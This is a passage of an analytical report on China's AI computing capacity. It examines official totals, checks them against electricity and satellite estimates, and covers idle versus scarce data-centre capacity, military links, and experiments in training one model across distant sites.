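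The article warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. It also adjusts for format, putting the 1,882 EFLOPS at "roughly 120 to 230" by the TOP500's FP64 standard. It does not explain the method, but the range corresponds to dividing by about 16 and 8. Those divisors look too small, because an H100 is about 29 times slower in FP64 than in FP16, which would leave about 65 EFLOPS. Chips designed mainly for AI, such as the H20, slow down much more. The bottom of the article's range is close to what the H100's FP32 speed would give, so the adjustment may have used the wrong format. The article's range reduces the ratio of 6,000 to between about 400 and 700, and the H100's slowdown would reduce it to about 200.

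One new entry has since made this comparison out of date. In June 2026 LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen built entirely from Chinese parts, took first place on the TOP500. It kept first place in November with 2.198 EFLOPS, ahead of the American El Capitan's 1.809, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). LineShine is about seven times as fast as all the earlier Chinese entries combined. If it had been on the list in April, the headline ratio would have been about 750, even though China's AI capacity would have been the same.

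LineShine also shows how much a ranking depends on precision. It runs on ordinary processors with no AI chips, so it is strong in 64-bit arithmetic. It came only fourth on a test that allows lower precision, and Tom's Hardware notes that El Capitan and two other American machines score several times higher on that test than on Linpack. LineShine was not much of a secret once its owners submitted it. Dongarra (2026) published a technical account, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, the same month.

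A vice-minister announced the national total at a press conference, but foreigners don't have the breakdown by site, owner and chip.

### Checking the total from outside

The most direct check would be to count the chips that China imported legally, those it smuggled in, and those that Huawei and other domestic firms produced. Smuggled chips are hard to count and Chinese makers publish little about their output, so any estimate has a wide margin of error. Other checks are easier, but none is conclusive.

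The American market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur project that China's intelligent computing will reach 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026, up 87.9 percent, as reported in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025, and the National Data Administration's total is about 16 percent higher. MIIT's count had already passed the 2026 estimate by the end of September. The gap is modest, and differences in timing or scope could explain it. But Inspur sells the servers in question and has an interest in a large market, so the agreement is weaker support than an independent estimate would be.

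Satellite-based estimates of individual sites come from people with less at stake than local officials. Epoch AI, an American research institute that tracks AI computing, has published two for sites in Inner Mongolia. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts a campus run by the data-centre operator VNET at 123,000 H100-equivalents, and its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Hohhot at 81,000. Together these come to about 200 EFLOPS. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) gives the regional total in August 2026 as 363,000 PFLOPS, or 363 EFLOPS. The two sites would account for more than half of that total, though the estimates date from a couple of months later. It is therefore unlikely that local officials inflated their number several times over.

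The figures for the city of Ulanqab are harder to reconcile. Epoch's estimate for the VNET campus alone is almost two-thirds of the 190,000 PFLOPS that the city reported in October, which leaves little for dozens of other projects. Either the estimate is too high or the city's figure is out of date. Epoch infers its numbers from cooling equipment, chip availability and chip efficiency, and any of these could be wrong. Local statistics also lag when a city is building this quickly.

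Electricity use gives a rough check on the national figure. Epoch's estimates for the two sites imply 1.8 to 2.1 kilowatts of computing equipment for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 1.6 million H100-equivalents reported for the end of 2025 would draw about 3 to 3.4 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads would raise this to 4 to 4.5 gigawatts if the ratio of 1.34 that CCPIT reports for very large facilities applied everywhere. Chinese data centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Xataka, an average of about 19 gigawatts. The reported AI capacity would need only about a fifth of that electricity, even if every chip ran at full load all year. Older and weaker chips would need more, but data centres use enough electricity to cover that. The official total is consistent with this electricity use, but so is a total half or twice as large.

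The same test in Ulanqab gives the opposite result, with data services using more electricity than the city's reported computing capacity should need. They used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85.2 percent in a year, according to Caixin Global (2026). That is an average of about 0.9 gigawatts, while the reported 190,000 PFLOPS should need no more than about 0.4 gigawatts before overheads. Ordinary servers are the most likely explanation, since the city attracted customers including Apple and the video company Kuaishou before the AI boom. But electricity readings don't distinguish ordinary servers from AI chips, so they could not on their own rule out that the city has more AI capacity than it reports.

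Official forecasts of computing growth can also be compared with forecasts of power demand. The research firm BloombergNEF expects the total power of the computing equipment in active use in China's data centres to more than double in five years, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). Official forecasters expect intelligent computing to grow almost fourfold by 2030. Both could be right if chips become more efficient and AI takes a larger share of the power. If efficiency stalled because Chinese factories could not make better chips, meeting the official forecast would take far more electricity.

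### Where the capacity is

By the official account, the eight hubs in the national plan held over 80 percent of China's AI ("intelligent") computing capacity at the end of March 2026, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). Hu put the share at nearly 90 percent three months later. For the share to rise that fast, almost all the capacity built that spring would have to be in the hubs, so some of the increase may again come from a difference in counting.

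The 80 percent share includes the three eastern hubs, so it is a weaker guide to capacity in the west than it seems. A data centre an hour's drive from Shanghai can count towards it, as can one in Ningxia.

ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* that the project has mostly pushed data centres into the outskirts of rich eastern cities. Its main evidence is a 2025 ranking of provinces by a research institute under MIIT. Hebei, next to Beijing, comes first, followed by Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. The rest of the top ten are Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Gansu and Ningxia, which are both hubs, are not in the top ten.

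The newsletter also questions the project's economic rationale. The NDRC justified the move west by saying that electricity can be 70 percent of a data centre's operating costs. But chips and construction cost much more than operations, and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity is only about 5 percent of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI facility over three years. A China Mobile manager in Inner Mongolia told state television that computing centres there pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai. On Zakaria's estimate, a saving of that size would cut the total cost by only a few percent. Staffing is another constraint. A 2021 report found that 87.5 percent of data-centre workers were in the north, east and south of the country.

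ChinaTalk is right that the slogan exaggerates and that the hub share is a poor measure of how far computing has moved inland. Its claim that the west has only "a handful of data centers" for the inference needs of a thinly populated region is harder to accept, because VNET says its Ulanqab campus is built for large language models and handles training work. The ranking is also from 2025, before much of the recent building, and it covers data centres in general, so it may be a weak guide to where the AI chips are.

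Capacity in western China has grown quickly. Qingyang, in Gansu, had no large server halls when the state chose it as a hub in 2021. By the end of 2025 its capacity exceeded 110,000 PFLOPS, People's Daily reports, and planners expect more than 200,000 by the end of 2026. Inner Mongolia's capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years. If most of Qingyang's capacity comes from AI chips, Qingyang and Inner Mongolia together held about a fifth of the national total in May 2026.

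Nearly all of Inner Mongolia's capacity is in the Horinger cluster, which covers the data-centre parks of Hohhot and Ulanqab. The cluster had 273,000 of the region's 297,000 PFLOPS in May, according to China Daily (2026). That is about 13 percent of the national total.

Ulanqab shows how fast this has happened. The city has fewer than two million people and until recently was best known for its potatoes. By the end of 2025 it had 84 data-centre projects, most of them for AI, according to Caixin Global. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the city's high-tech zone had signed 109 projects, with planned investment of more than 700 billion yuan. Builders had finished 720,000 server racks, of which 460,000 were running. Announcements of new capacity can therefore overstate how much is in use, since more than a third of the finished racks were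 not yet operating.

The largest project, the Galaxy Campus of the green-energy company Envision, opened in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Xataka reports that it has room for up to a million AI chips, and that DeepSeek plans to add a gigawatt of its own in the city this year. Like other inland hubs, the city has strong wind for power and a cool climate, with an average temperature of about 5 degrees.

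Ulanqab partly supports each side of the argument over the westward shift. It is in an inland region that the state chose for development, but it is under two hours from Beijing by high-speed train, which makes it look rather like a distant suburb of the capital, as ChinaTalk would predict. A site in Qingyang or Zhongwei is a better test of whether companies will move their AI work deep into the interior.

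This degree of concentration mostly helps foreign observers, because the large sites are few enough for a small team of analysts to follow. MIIT counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September 2026, up from the 42 that the National Data Administration had reported nine months earlier. Together they hold at least 520,000 chips, and probably many more, since some are far above the threshold.

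### One large run against the total

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, five times the illustrative run used earlier, in 90 days. Developers rarely publish the size of their runs, so this figure is an assumption, and the largest runs of late 2026 may well be bigger.

A training run that uses 5×10^26 FLOP over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, must average about 64 EFLOPS of useful work. If the chips average 35 percent of peak speed, the run needs about 184 EFLOPS of installed capacity, equivalent to about 186,000 H100s.

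| Capacity | EFLOPS | Share the run would take |
|---|---|---|
| National total, September 2026 | 2,592 | 7 percent |
| National total, end of 2025 | 1,590 | 12 percent |
| MIIT's pool, September 2026 | 362 | 51 percent |
| Horinger cluster, May 2026 | 273 | 67 percent |
| VNET's Ulanqab campus, Epoch's estimate | about 122 | 151 percent |
| Trial platform's schedulable capacity, end of 2025 | 110 | 167 percent |

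The run is small compared with the national total. China added about 400 EFLOPS in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what the run needs. But the run is too large to finish in 90 days on the capacity that the trial platform could schedule. Using only that capacity, the state would need every chip for about 150 days and would have to turn away all other customers during that time. The run would take about four and a half months at the VNET campus. Epoch expects that campus to reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, twice what the run needs, and at that point the campus could handle the run without pooling.

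The requirement rises to about 320 EFLOPS if the run achieves only 20 percent of peak, which is plausible on unfamiliar chips, and halves if the run lasts 180 days instead of 90. A run ten times as large would need about 1,840 EFLOPS, or 71 percent of the capacity China reported in September, and would disrupt AI services across the country.

The official totals alone are too coarse to show whether the capacity needed for a 5×10^26 FLOP training run is missing from them. The run requires 184 EFLOPS, less than the 215 EFLOPS difference between the two official counts for June 2026.

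## What the capacity is used for, and how much sits idle

In 2024 and 2025 the usual complaint about China's new data centres was that they stood empty. By 2026 Tencent and others were complaining that they could not get enough computing power. Both complaints are well supported, and both can be true because many of the idle chips are not the ones customers want.

### The overbuilding of 2023 and 2024

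Local governments, state telecom carriers and private investors built AI data centres faster than customers appeared. A government-backed consultancy counted more than 250 centres built or under construction by June 2024, according to *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post story (Pan, 2024). Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center, which is affiliated with the NDRC, warned in April 2024 that many localities were following their suppliers' sales plans instead of market demand. An employee of a Chinese chip start-up told the newspaper that provinces gave little thought to how a centre would operate once finished.

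Reuters, in a story carried by Malay Mail (2025), used government procurement documents to estimate that state investment in data centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The total for the first part of 2025 was 12.4 billion, most of it in Xinjiang. Local governments and companies cancelled 11 projects in 2023, but more than 100 in the 18 months before the story appeared in July 2025. A project manager at a server company said that investors had expected government bodies and state firms to be the buyers.

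Some companies may never have meant to run a computing business. *China's Compute Year in Review*, from the Chinese-translation newsletter ChinAI, summarises an investigation by the technology outlet Leiphone into computing leases. In one scheme, cloud providers split a project between them, and a company that did 20 percent of the work booked all of the revenue to raise its share price. Announcements from this period are therefore a poor guide to how much computing anyone was using.

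The best-known figure for idle capacity dates from March 2025. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises reporting by Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review, who cited Chinese news outlets for the claim that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused. A few months later, four of Reuters' sources put utilisation at 20 to 30 percent. The two figures are consistent, but neither is defined, and both may reflect the same talk within the industry.

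### The government's response and the plan to sell the surplus

The NDRC began a nationwide assessment of the sector in early 2025. It tightened scrutiny of data centres planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects, according to Malay Mail. A person familiar with the matter said new projects would need a purchase agreement for their computing and would have to meet a minimum rate of use. The source did not give the thresholds.

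The government tried to find customers elsewhere for centres that already existed. MIIT was working with the three state carriers on a network that could sell surplus computing from many data centres through one platform. Chen Yili of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, told a conference in June 2025 that "everything will be handed over to our cloud" for scheduling. His slides gave the same 2028 target as the interconnection plan that MIIT had released on 30 May. CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025) described that plan as a way to make public computing easier to use, whoever provides it. Chen was probably giving an early description of the exchanges and platforms that the ministry has been building since.

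Reuters' sources doubted that it would work. The centres used incompatible chips, and many remote sites still missed the 20-millisecond target for network delay. Officials have since reported progress on delays. In June 2026 China Securities Journal reported that delays between the eight hubs, and from every province to the hubs, had fallen below 20 milliseconds. Carriers had laid 145 trunk cables around the hubs by then.

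Cities also subsidize customers' use of the machines. Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers and a further 20 million for vouchers to use AI models, according to a newspaper page on the National Bureau of Statistics website.

### The case that the capacity is underused

*Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in The Strategist by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in May 2026, makes the fullest recent case that China overbuilt data centres. It argues that cheap power gives China an advantage in AI only if the data centres have customers and can work together. Inland officials competed for data centres to raise local growth, even in provinces outside the plan. Shaanxi, which has no hub, built 22 large ones. Beijing and Shanghai offered customers better vouchers than some western cities did, which kept demand in the east.

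The western sites also struggled to attract skilled staff, and some lacked enough fibre to move large volumes of data quickly. Work that needs an instant response stayed near its users. Guizhou, often presented as the project's success story, has not made a profit on its data centres despite large subsidies. Xi Jinping asked local officials whether every province really had to develop AI and computing.

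These arguments explain well why the boom went wrong, but they are weaker evidence about 2026. The Strategist puts utilisation at some western centres as low as 20 to 30 percent, against a policy goal of 60. It cites no source for that range, which Reuters had published ten months earlier. Its figure for China's capacity, 268 EFLOPS, dates from 2024, and most of the AI capacity that officials now report came later. The article also treats electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent for centres with Chinese chips as a sign of weak demand, although it says the subsidies were meant to cover the extra power those chips consume.

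### The shortage of 2026

Developers measure demand for inference in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. China's daily use passed 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, more than a thousand times the level of early 2024, according to National Data Administration figures in China Securities Journal. In July, a spokesperson for the statistics bureau put daily use at several hundred trillion, Global Times reported.

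How much of China's capacity those tokens need depends on the models. Processing one token takes roughly two operations for each model parameter used. If the average model uses 10 billion parameters per token, 140 trillion tokens a day require about 32 EFLOPS of useful work, or 160 EFLOPS of installed chips running at a fifth of peak speed. At 50 billion parameters per token, they require about 810 EFLOPS of installed chips. These estimates would be 9 and 43 percent of the capacity China reported for the end of March. The inputs are assumptions, but the range shows that token counts alone cannot prove a national shortage.

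The companies' own statements are stronger evidence. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that the company had never quite had enough computing and that supply was still limiting token use. He believed no chip maker could make enough to meet demand. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, which was less than planned. Its president said the company wanted more AI chips but for a long time could not buy them.

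Tencent is short of good chips, which could be true even if thousands of racks sit empty. But other evidence also counts against the view that China's data centers are mostly empty. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, call that view a lazy assumption. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities totaling over 24 gigawatts and found that the largest cloud company leases a fifth of national capacity. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data, and a lease does not show that the tenant's machines are busy. Still, a company is unlikely to lease so much space without expecting to use it.

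Supporters of the network say that scheduling has already reduced the number of idle chips. Cao Zhiguang, a manager at a subsidiary of Sugon, said in the Xinhua feature in 贵阳日报 that utilisation across the National Supercomputing Internet had risen from under 50 percent to full load. Sugon supplies the network's core node. Cao credited moving jobs between centres and shifting work away from busy hours, but the article gives neither dates nor a method of measurement. The surge in demand would also have filled machines without better scheduling, so his claim is weak evidence that scheduling caused the rise.

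### What the utilisation figures measure

"Utilisation" can mean the share of racks that hold servers, the share of chips that customers have rented, the share of time that chips are running, or the average share of peak speed they reach, counting idle time. If a company rents every chip in a hall, runs them a fifth of the time, and gets 35 percent of peak speed while they run, the hall's utilisation is 100 percent by chips rented, 20 percent by running time, and 7 percent by average speed.

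| Published | Figure | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Under 5% | Ordinary processors in privately held servers | State Information Center, in Pan |
| March 2025 | Up to 80% unused | Newly built computing resources | Chinese news outlets, via AIwire |
| July 2025 | 20–30% | Data centres, no definition given | Four sources, in Malay Mail |
| 2026 | 36.8% | Intelligent computing in 2025 | Research institute under MIIT |
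| May 2026 | As low as 20–30% | Some western data centres | The Strategist |
| June 2026 | Under 60% | Average for AI computing centres | Xia Lixue of Infinigence, in China Securities Journal |
| June 2026 | Rarely above 20% | AI chips that most customers use for a single purpose | Fang Lei of DataCanvas, in China Securities Journal |
| Mid-2026 | 71.4% | All computing facilities | MIIT |
| July 2026 | Under 50%, then full load | National Supercomputing Internet | Sugon manager, in the Xinhua feature |

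The 5 percent figure is the easiest to misuse because it is for ordinary processors, not AI chips. Xia and Fang both run companies that sell ways to use computing more efficiently, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. MIIT's 71.4 percent may be the share of racks that are occupied, which would explain why it is so much higher than the others.

Electricity use gives a rough check on how much of the capacity is used. China had 13.73 million standard racks in use at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's summary of the National Data Administration's annual report. At a nominal 2.5 kilowatts each, they could draw about 34 gigawatts. Data centres drew an average of about 19 gigawatts that year, or about 14.5 after subtracting cooling and other overheads at the rate for very large sites. That is about 42 percent of the racks' nominal power. The true share was probably somewhat higher,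 because the year-end count includes racks added during the year. Idle servers that are switched on also draw power, so this share does not measure useful work.

### Why idle and scarce capacity coexist

Computing power was still in surplus and shortage at the same time in November 2026, according to a conference talk by Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). The chips on offer did not match what customers wanted in model, time or place. A Tencent Financial Cloud executive estimated that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to the Russian news agency Prime.

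How much capacity sits idle depends mostly on the type of chip. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports a shortage of advanced capacity while some lower- and mid-tier chips sit underused, partly because software will not run on them. Advanced chips also rent for more. Shanghai Metals Market's price review *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* put the monthly rent around Shanghai for a server with H100s at 82,500 yuan in the week to 24 September 2026. A server with A100s, Nvidia's previous generation, rented for 37,500 yuan, and one with Huawei's 910B chips for about 20,000.

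The 910B has roughly the same peak speed as the A100 but rents for little more than half the price. Contract terms may differ, but software is probably a large part of the reason. Most AI programs were written for Nvidia chips, and CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) says that companies can face heavy costs for rewriting code when they move a model to another maker's chips. Age alone does not make a chip unwanted, since the A100 came out in 2020 and its rent was still rising.

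Government policy added to the problem. Pan reports that officials tacitly told many state-backed centres to prefer Chinese hardware. A former SenseTime manager said those chips worked only with certain models. A company that wanted to train a foreign model had to find Nvidia chips elsewhere.

Many centres are also too small to train a frontier model. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, found capacity figures for 94 operating AI data centres, which total about 350 EFLOPS including planned expansions. That averages 3.7 EFLOPS each, equivalent to fewer than 4,000 H100s. A centre of that size can serve a chatbot or adapt an existing model for a local company.

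Distance is becoming less of an obstacle. Fang said the yearly rent for a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing had fallen from more than a million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000 in two years. Timing is harder to fix, because many customers rent chips for a month or a year and use them only now and then. Fang compared this to keeping a hired car on standby for a month and driving it for two or three days. His company sells computing by usage, so he had a reason to stress the waste.

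Many idle chips are the wrong type, in small groups, or already rented to someone who is not using them, so the idle capacity that could support a large training run is much smaller than the total. Nobody has published an estimate of this usable capacity.

### Documented civilian uses

Inference is the largest use that sources describe. ByteDance's Doubao models handled more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March, according to CAICT. If the national total of 140 trillion a day is counted the same way, ByteDance accounts for about 85 percent of it. ByteDance rents or owns the machines it needs, so this traffic is evidence of how China's AI chips are used, but not of what the state's scheduling platforms do.

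The jobs described in accounts of the platforms are much smaller. A Shenzhen platform draws on more than 130 pools across the country, with 17 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. It supports a legal model for the city's intermediate court that recognises and extracts information from 48 common types of court document. A platform in Sichuan has connected about half an EFLOPS from China Mobile and serves a little over ten customers, including a logistics company. The Shanghai platform serves schools and universities, and CAICT lists drug screening and astrophysical simulation among its uses. In Yichang, Hubei, a scheme for one-person companies offers low-cost computing to founders such as Xie Chunhua, who runs three software products on his own.

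The clearest case of model training on remote pooled capacity is also in Shenzhen. Singularity Lab (奇点实验室), a start-up that grew out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, trained a large model on computing in Guizhou that the platform arranged. This was ordinary remote computing, not a run split between sites. CAICT does not give the model's name, its size or the number of chips used. The account comes from the platform's supporters, but the claim is modest and easy to believe.

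No public source documents a frontier-scale training run on the pooled capacity. CAICT says that Baidu's Ernie and Huawei's Pangu models relied on AI computing centres, but does not link their training to any state scheduling platform. Even if one customer had used all 17 EFLOPS on the Shenzhen platform, the illustrative run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken almost seven months at a third of peak speed.

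The operators' brochures advertise projects as small as a court's document reader, so they would almost certainly include a frontier model trained openly on their platforms. The absence of one is good evidence that no such public project exists, but not that there is no secret one.

### Military use

Strider and SCSP make the strongest public case for military use of Chinese AI data centres. They identified 207 centres, of which 106 were operating, and 318 organisations that own, run or supply them. Adding parent companies brought the total to 856 organisations, 88 of which had at least one tie to the armed forces, the defence industry or an organisation under American restrictions.

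Some 59 organisations had links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), 53 to the defence industry and 29 to entities on American restriction lists, with some organisations in more than one group. The PLA group includes registered suppliers, and a company can be one just because it sells office software. The links show who might be willing to work for the military, but not that any military job ran in a particular data centre. Much of the underlying data is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

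The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center is the most direct example, because it advertises "smart military" services, including drone development, military databases and image analysis for combat. The advertisement is documented, but the report names no military customer and describes no completed job. The report also lists Huawei among the founders, although the centre's accelerators are DCUs, which Huawei does not make. The case study may have combined two facilities in the same city, leaving it unclear which one offered the services.

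The case for military use of an underwater data centre in Hainan is based on who owns it. Two of its owners, Highlander and Sinnet, have ties to military organisations, and the United States sanctioned Highlander in 2022. The centre's documented use is civilian, running assistants based on DeepSeek's models. The report also suggests that Chinese data centres in Belt and Road countries could give the PLA computing capacity abroad, but it infers this from their location and offers no case where it has happened.

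The evidence about military software is better. Xiamen Yuanting, a software company, sells a model called Tianji for planning strikes and managing intelligence. Strider and SCSP list 14 senior PLA and Central Military Commission bodies among the company's clients, but do not say where the model was trained or where it runs. They say they found no direct evidence of military use of models from Zhipu, a developer that appears in PLA procurement records.

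Military users may not need a shared network for many of these tasks. In early 2025, when hospitals, local governments and the armed forces were reported to be adopting DeepSeek, the models often ran on "all-in-one machines", according to ChinAI. These servers come with a model already installed, so an organisation can run it on its own premises. Training a large military model from scratch would need far more computing, and there is no public example of the PLA doing so on pooled capacity.

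## Whether distant Chinese data centres can train one model together

Many of China's AI centres are too small to train a frontier model alone, so pooling them would help with a very large run only if several centres could train the same model together. The scheduling platforms mostly match each job to one centre. Centres that share a job depend on long-distance links to exchange data, and these carry far less than the cables inside a data centre.

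### Why a pool of chips is not one machine

Developers divide a training run among chips in three main ways and usually combine them. In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. At the end of each step, the groups add up the adjustments they have calculated so that every copy changes in the same way. In pipeline parallelism, one group of chips holds the first layers, another holds the next layers, and so on. Each group passes its intermediate results forward and later receives corrections back. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within a single layer, so the chips must exchange partial results several times per layer.

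Distance affects these methods very differently. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, that data parallelism needs hundreds of gigabits per second (Gbps) in a cluster of about a thousand chips. Pipeline parallelism moves a few gigabytes for each small batch of text and needs only tens of Gbps. Tensor parallelism needs a response within microseconds, which rules out long distances. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 2,000 kilometres of fibre. If a model had 100 layers and its chips exchanged results four times per layer over that distance, the delay alone would add 4 seconds to every small batch.

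Links inside a single site are much faster. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* (2024) describes a cluster of 18,432 AI processors that exchange data at more than 35 gigabytes per second, or 280 Gbps, presumably for each chip. At that rate, about four chips could fill a long-distance link of 1 terabit per second (Tbps, or 1,000 Gbps). Ordinary cloud networks cope badly with training even within a site. *面向大模型时代的网络基础设施研究*, by Alibaba Cloud engineers, reports that the traffic is hard to spread evenly and that training is highly sensitive to network faults. The engineers designed a special network that joins 15,000 GPUs in one block.

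### The cost of a full exchange

Suppose two distant sites each hold a copy of a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes per parameter, each site must send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, at every training step. Over a 1 Tbps link that takes 16 seconds. The 10 milliseconds of travel time adds little, because the sites make one large transfer per step instead of hundreds of small ones.

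Each step in a large training run typically lasts from a few seconds to a few tens of seconds. If the chips compute for 16 seconds and then wait 16 seconds for the exchange, the run takes twice as long as it would at one site. If they compute for only 4 seconds, they spend 80 percent of the time waiting. Adding sites lengthens the exchange, because with the usual ring method each of *N* sites sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the model. Joining one site in each of the eight hubs would raise the traffic to 3.5 terabytes per site and the exchange time to 28 seconds.

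A link of this speed is realistic in China. Guangzhou Municipal Government (2023) reported the launch of a 1.2 Tbps research backbone running more than 3,000 kilometres between Beijing, Wuhan and Guangzhou. But a training run would need the backbone's entire capacity. Trunk routes of 400 Gbps are more common, and 聯合新聞網's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) lists two in Hubei province. The table assumes 16 seconds of computing per step and chips that sit idle during each exchange.

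| Link speed | Time to exchange 2 terabytes | Time spent computing, exchange at every step | Time spent computing, exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Gbps | 320 seconds | 5 percent | 83 percent |
| 400 Gbps | 40 seconds | 29 percent | 98 percent |
| 1 Tbps | 16 seconds | 50 percent | 99 percent |
| 1.2 Tbps | 13 seconds | 55 percent | 99 percent |

The last column shows why researchers have worked on exchanging less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that such methods often cut communication by a factor of up to 500. The model INTELLECT-1 was trained on GPUs on different continents over ordinary internet connections, with an exchange only every 38 minutes.

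The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, because each learns from its own share of the text. Averaging them may produce a worse model than keeping them synchronised throughout, so the developer may have to use more computing to reach the same quality. INTELLECT-1 and similar models, with around 10 billion parameters, performed worse than others of their size, though Kryś and colleagues caution that the projects aimed mainly to show that the method was feasible. They left open whether the method could match conventional training at the frontier.

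### Liu Yunjie's article in *Qiushi*

Liu Yunjie makes the strongest Chinese claim for training across distant data centres in his *Qiushi* article, where he argues for one immense national supercomputer. He compares the network to high-speed rail, with computing centres as the stations. He says China ranks second in the world in total computing capacity, but that this does not guarantee it uses the capacity well.

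In Ginger River Review's translation, Liu says that Chinese tests of training across 2,000 kilometres reached 98 percent of the efficiency of a single-site cluster. He also warns that traditional networks lose too much data. He writes that transmission efficiency falls by half when more than 0.5 percent of packets, the small pieces into which a network divides data, are lost, and falls almost to zero above 1 percent.

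Such small loss rates can do this much damage because long links have so much data in transit at once. On a 1 Tbps link with a round trip of 20 milliseconds, the sender transmits about 2.5 gigabytes before it can detect a loss. That is roughly 600,000 packets of 4 kilobytes, and a 1 percent loss rate would lose 6,000 of them. The method that AI chips commonly use to read each other's memory across a network was designed for links that lose almost nothing, and it may resend large amounts of data after a single loss. Liu does not identify the experiments behind his thresholds, which would vary with the method of transmission, but his general point is standard. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024) also conclude in *智算中心高性能网络技术研究进展* that AI centres need networks almost free of packet loss.

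Liu led the construction of the Future Network Test Facility, the research network he presents as a solution, so he is not a neutral judge of it. He was also the lead author of *数算融合网络技术发展研究* (2025), which recommended large-scale cooperation between computing centres to overcome the limits of single sites.

### The Future Network Test Facility

The Future Network Test Facility, officially called China Environment for Network Innovation in English, is a nationwide network for experiments. It opened in Nanjing on 3 December 2025, according to Jin Feng's report for Science and Technology Daily, *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025). It covers 40 cities with more than 55,000 kilometres of optical connections. Its main attraction is a deterministic network, which reserves capacity so that delay and packet loss stay within fixed limits whatever other users are doing.

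At the opening, engineers moved 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Wuhan in about 1.6 hours. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) compares this with 699 days over the traditional internet. The comparison is flattering because 699 days implies a speed below 10 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. The faster transfer implies about 100 Gbps. Jin describes channels of 50 Gbps each, so the transfer may have used more than one.

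A second demonstration is more relevant to training. Engineers set up one reserved channel and one ordinary channel, each of 50 Gbps, then added 50 Gbps of competing traffic. The reserved channel kept its speed, while the ordinary one fell from about 42 Gbps to less than 1. A training run that shares a public network could lose bandwidth in the same way, which would leave all its chips waiting.

Liu told Jin Feng that training a model with around 100 billion parameters on the facility takes more than 500,000 steps of about 16 seconds each. That comes to about 93 days. Without the reserved capacity, competing traffic would add more than 20 seconds to each step, or nearly four months to the run. In the same interview he gave the figure of 98 percent over 2,000 kilometres, but did not say which chips the team had used or how many.

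### The test behind the 98 percent

The figure probably comes from the white paper by Zhou and colleagues, which Liu's laboratory published in August 2025. The distance is the same, and the paper's best result is 97.95 percent. But Liu didn't name the test in either statement, and none of the paper's step times is close to 16 seconds, so he may also have had other experiments in mind.

The paper describes clusters at data centres in Qingyang, in the west, and Hangzhou, on the coast, connected by 2,000 kilometres of fibre. The main tests used 24 Nvidia H20 chips, split between the sites, and an enlarged, 101-billion-parameter version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B. The paper does not give the normal speed of the link. The lab's own staff measured how long each step took and how many tokens each chip processed per second.

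| Set-up | Seconds per step | Efficiency compared with one site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 30 text sequences per step | 60.7 | 100 percent |
| Two sites | 68.4 | 89 percent |
| Two sites with competing traffic | 171.1 | 35 percent |
| Two sites with competing traffic and reserved capacity | 70.2 | 86 percent |
| Two sites with the link cut to 0.4 Gbps | 185.3 | 33 percent |
| Two sites, computing while data travel | 64.4 | 94 percent |
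| One site, 128 text sequences per step | 210.4 | 100 percent |
| Two sites, 128 text sequences per step | 214.8 | 98 percent |

The 98 percent comes from the last two rows. Distance added 4.4 seconds to a step of 210 seconds, a much smaller share than the 7.7 seconds it added to a step of 61 seconds. A larger batch improves the ratio because the chips do more work between delays. It can also make learning less efficient, since the model gets fewer corrections for the same amount of text. The tests measured speed but not how well the model learned.

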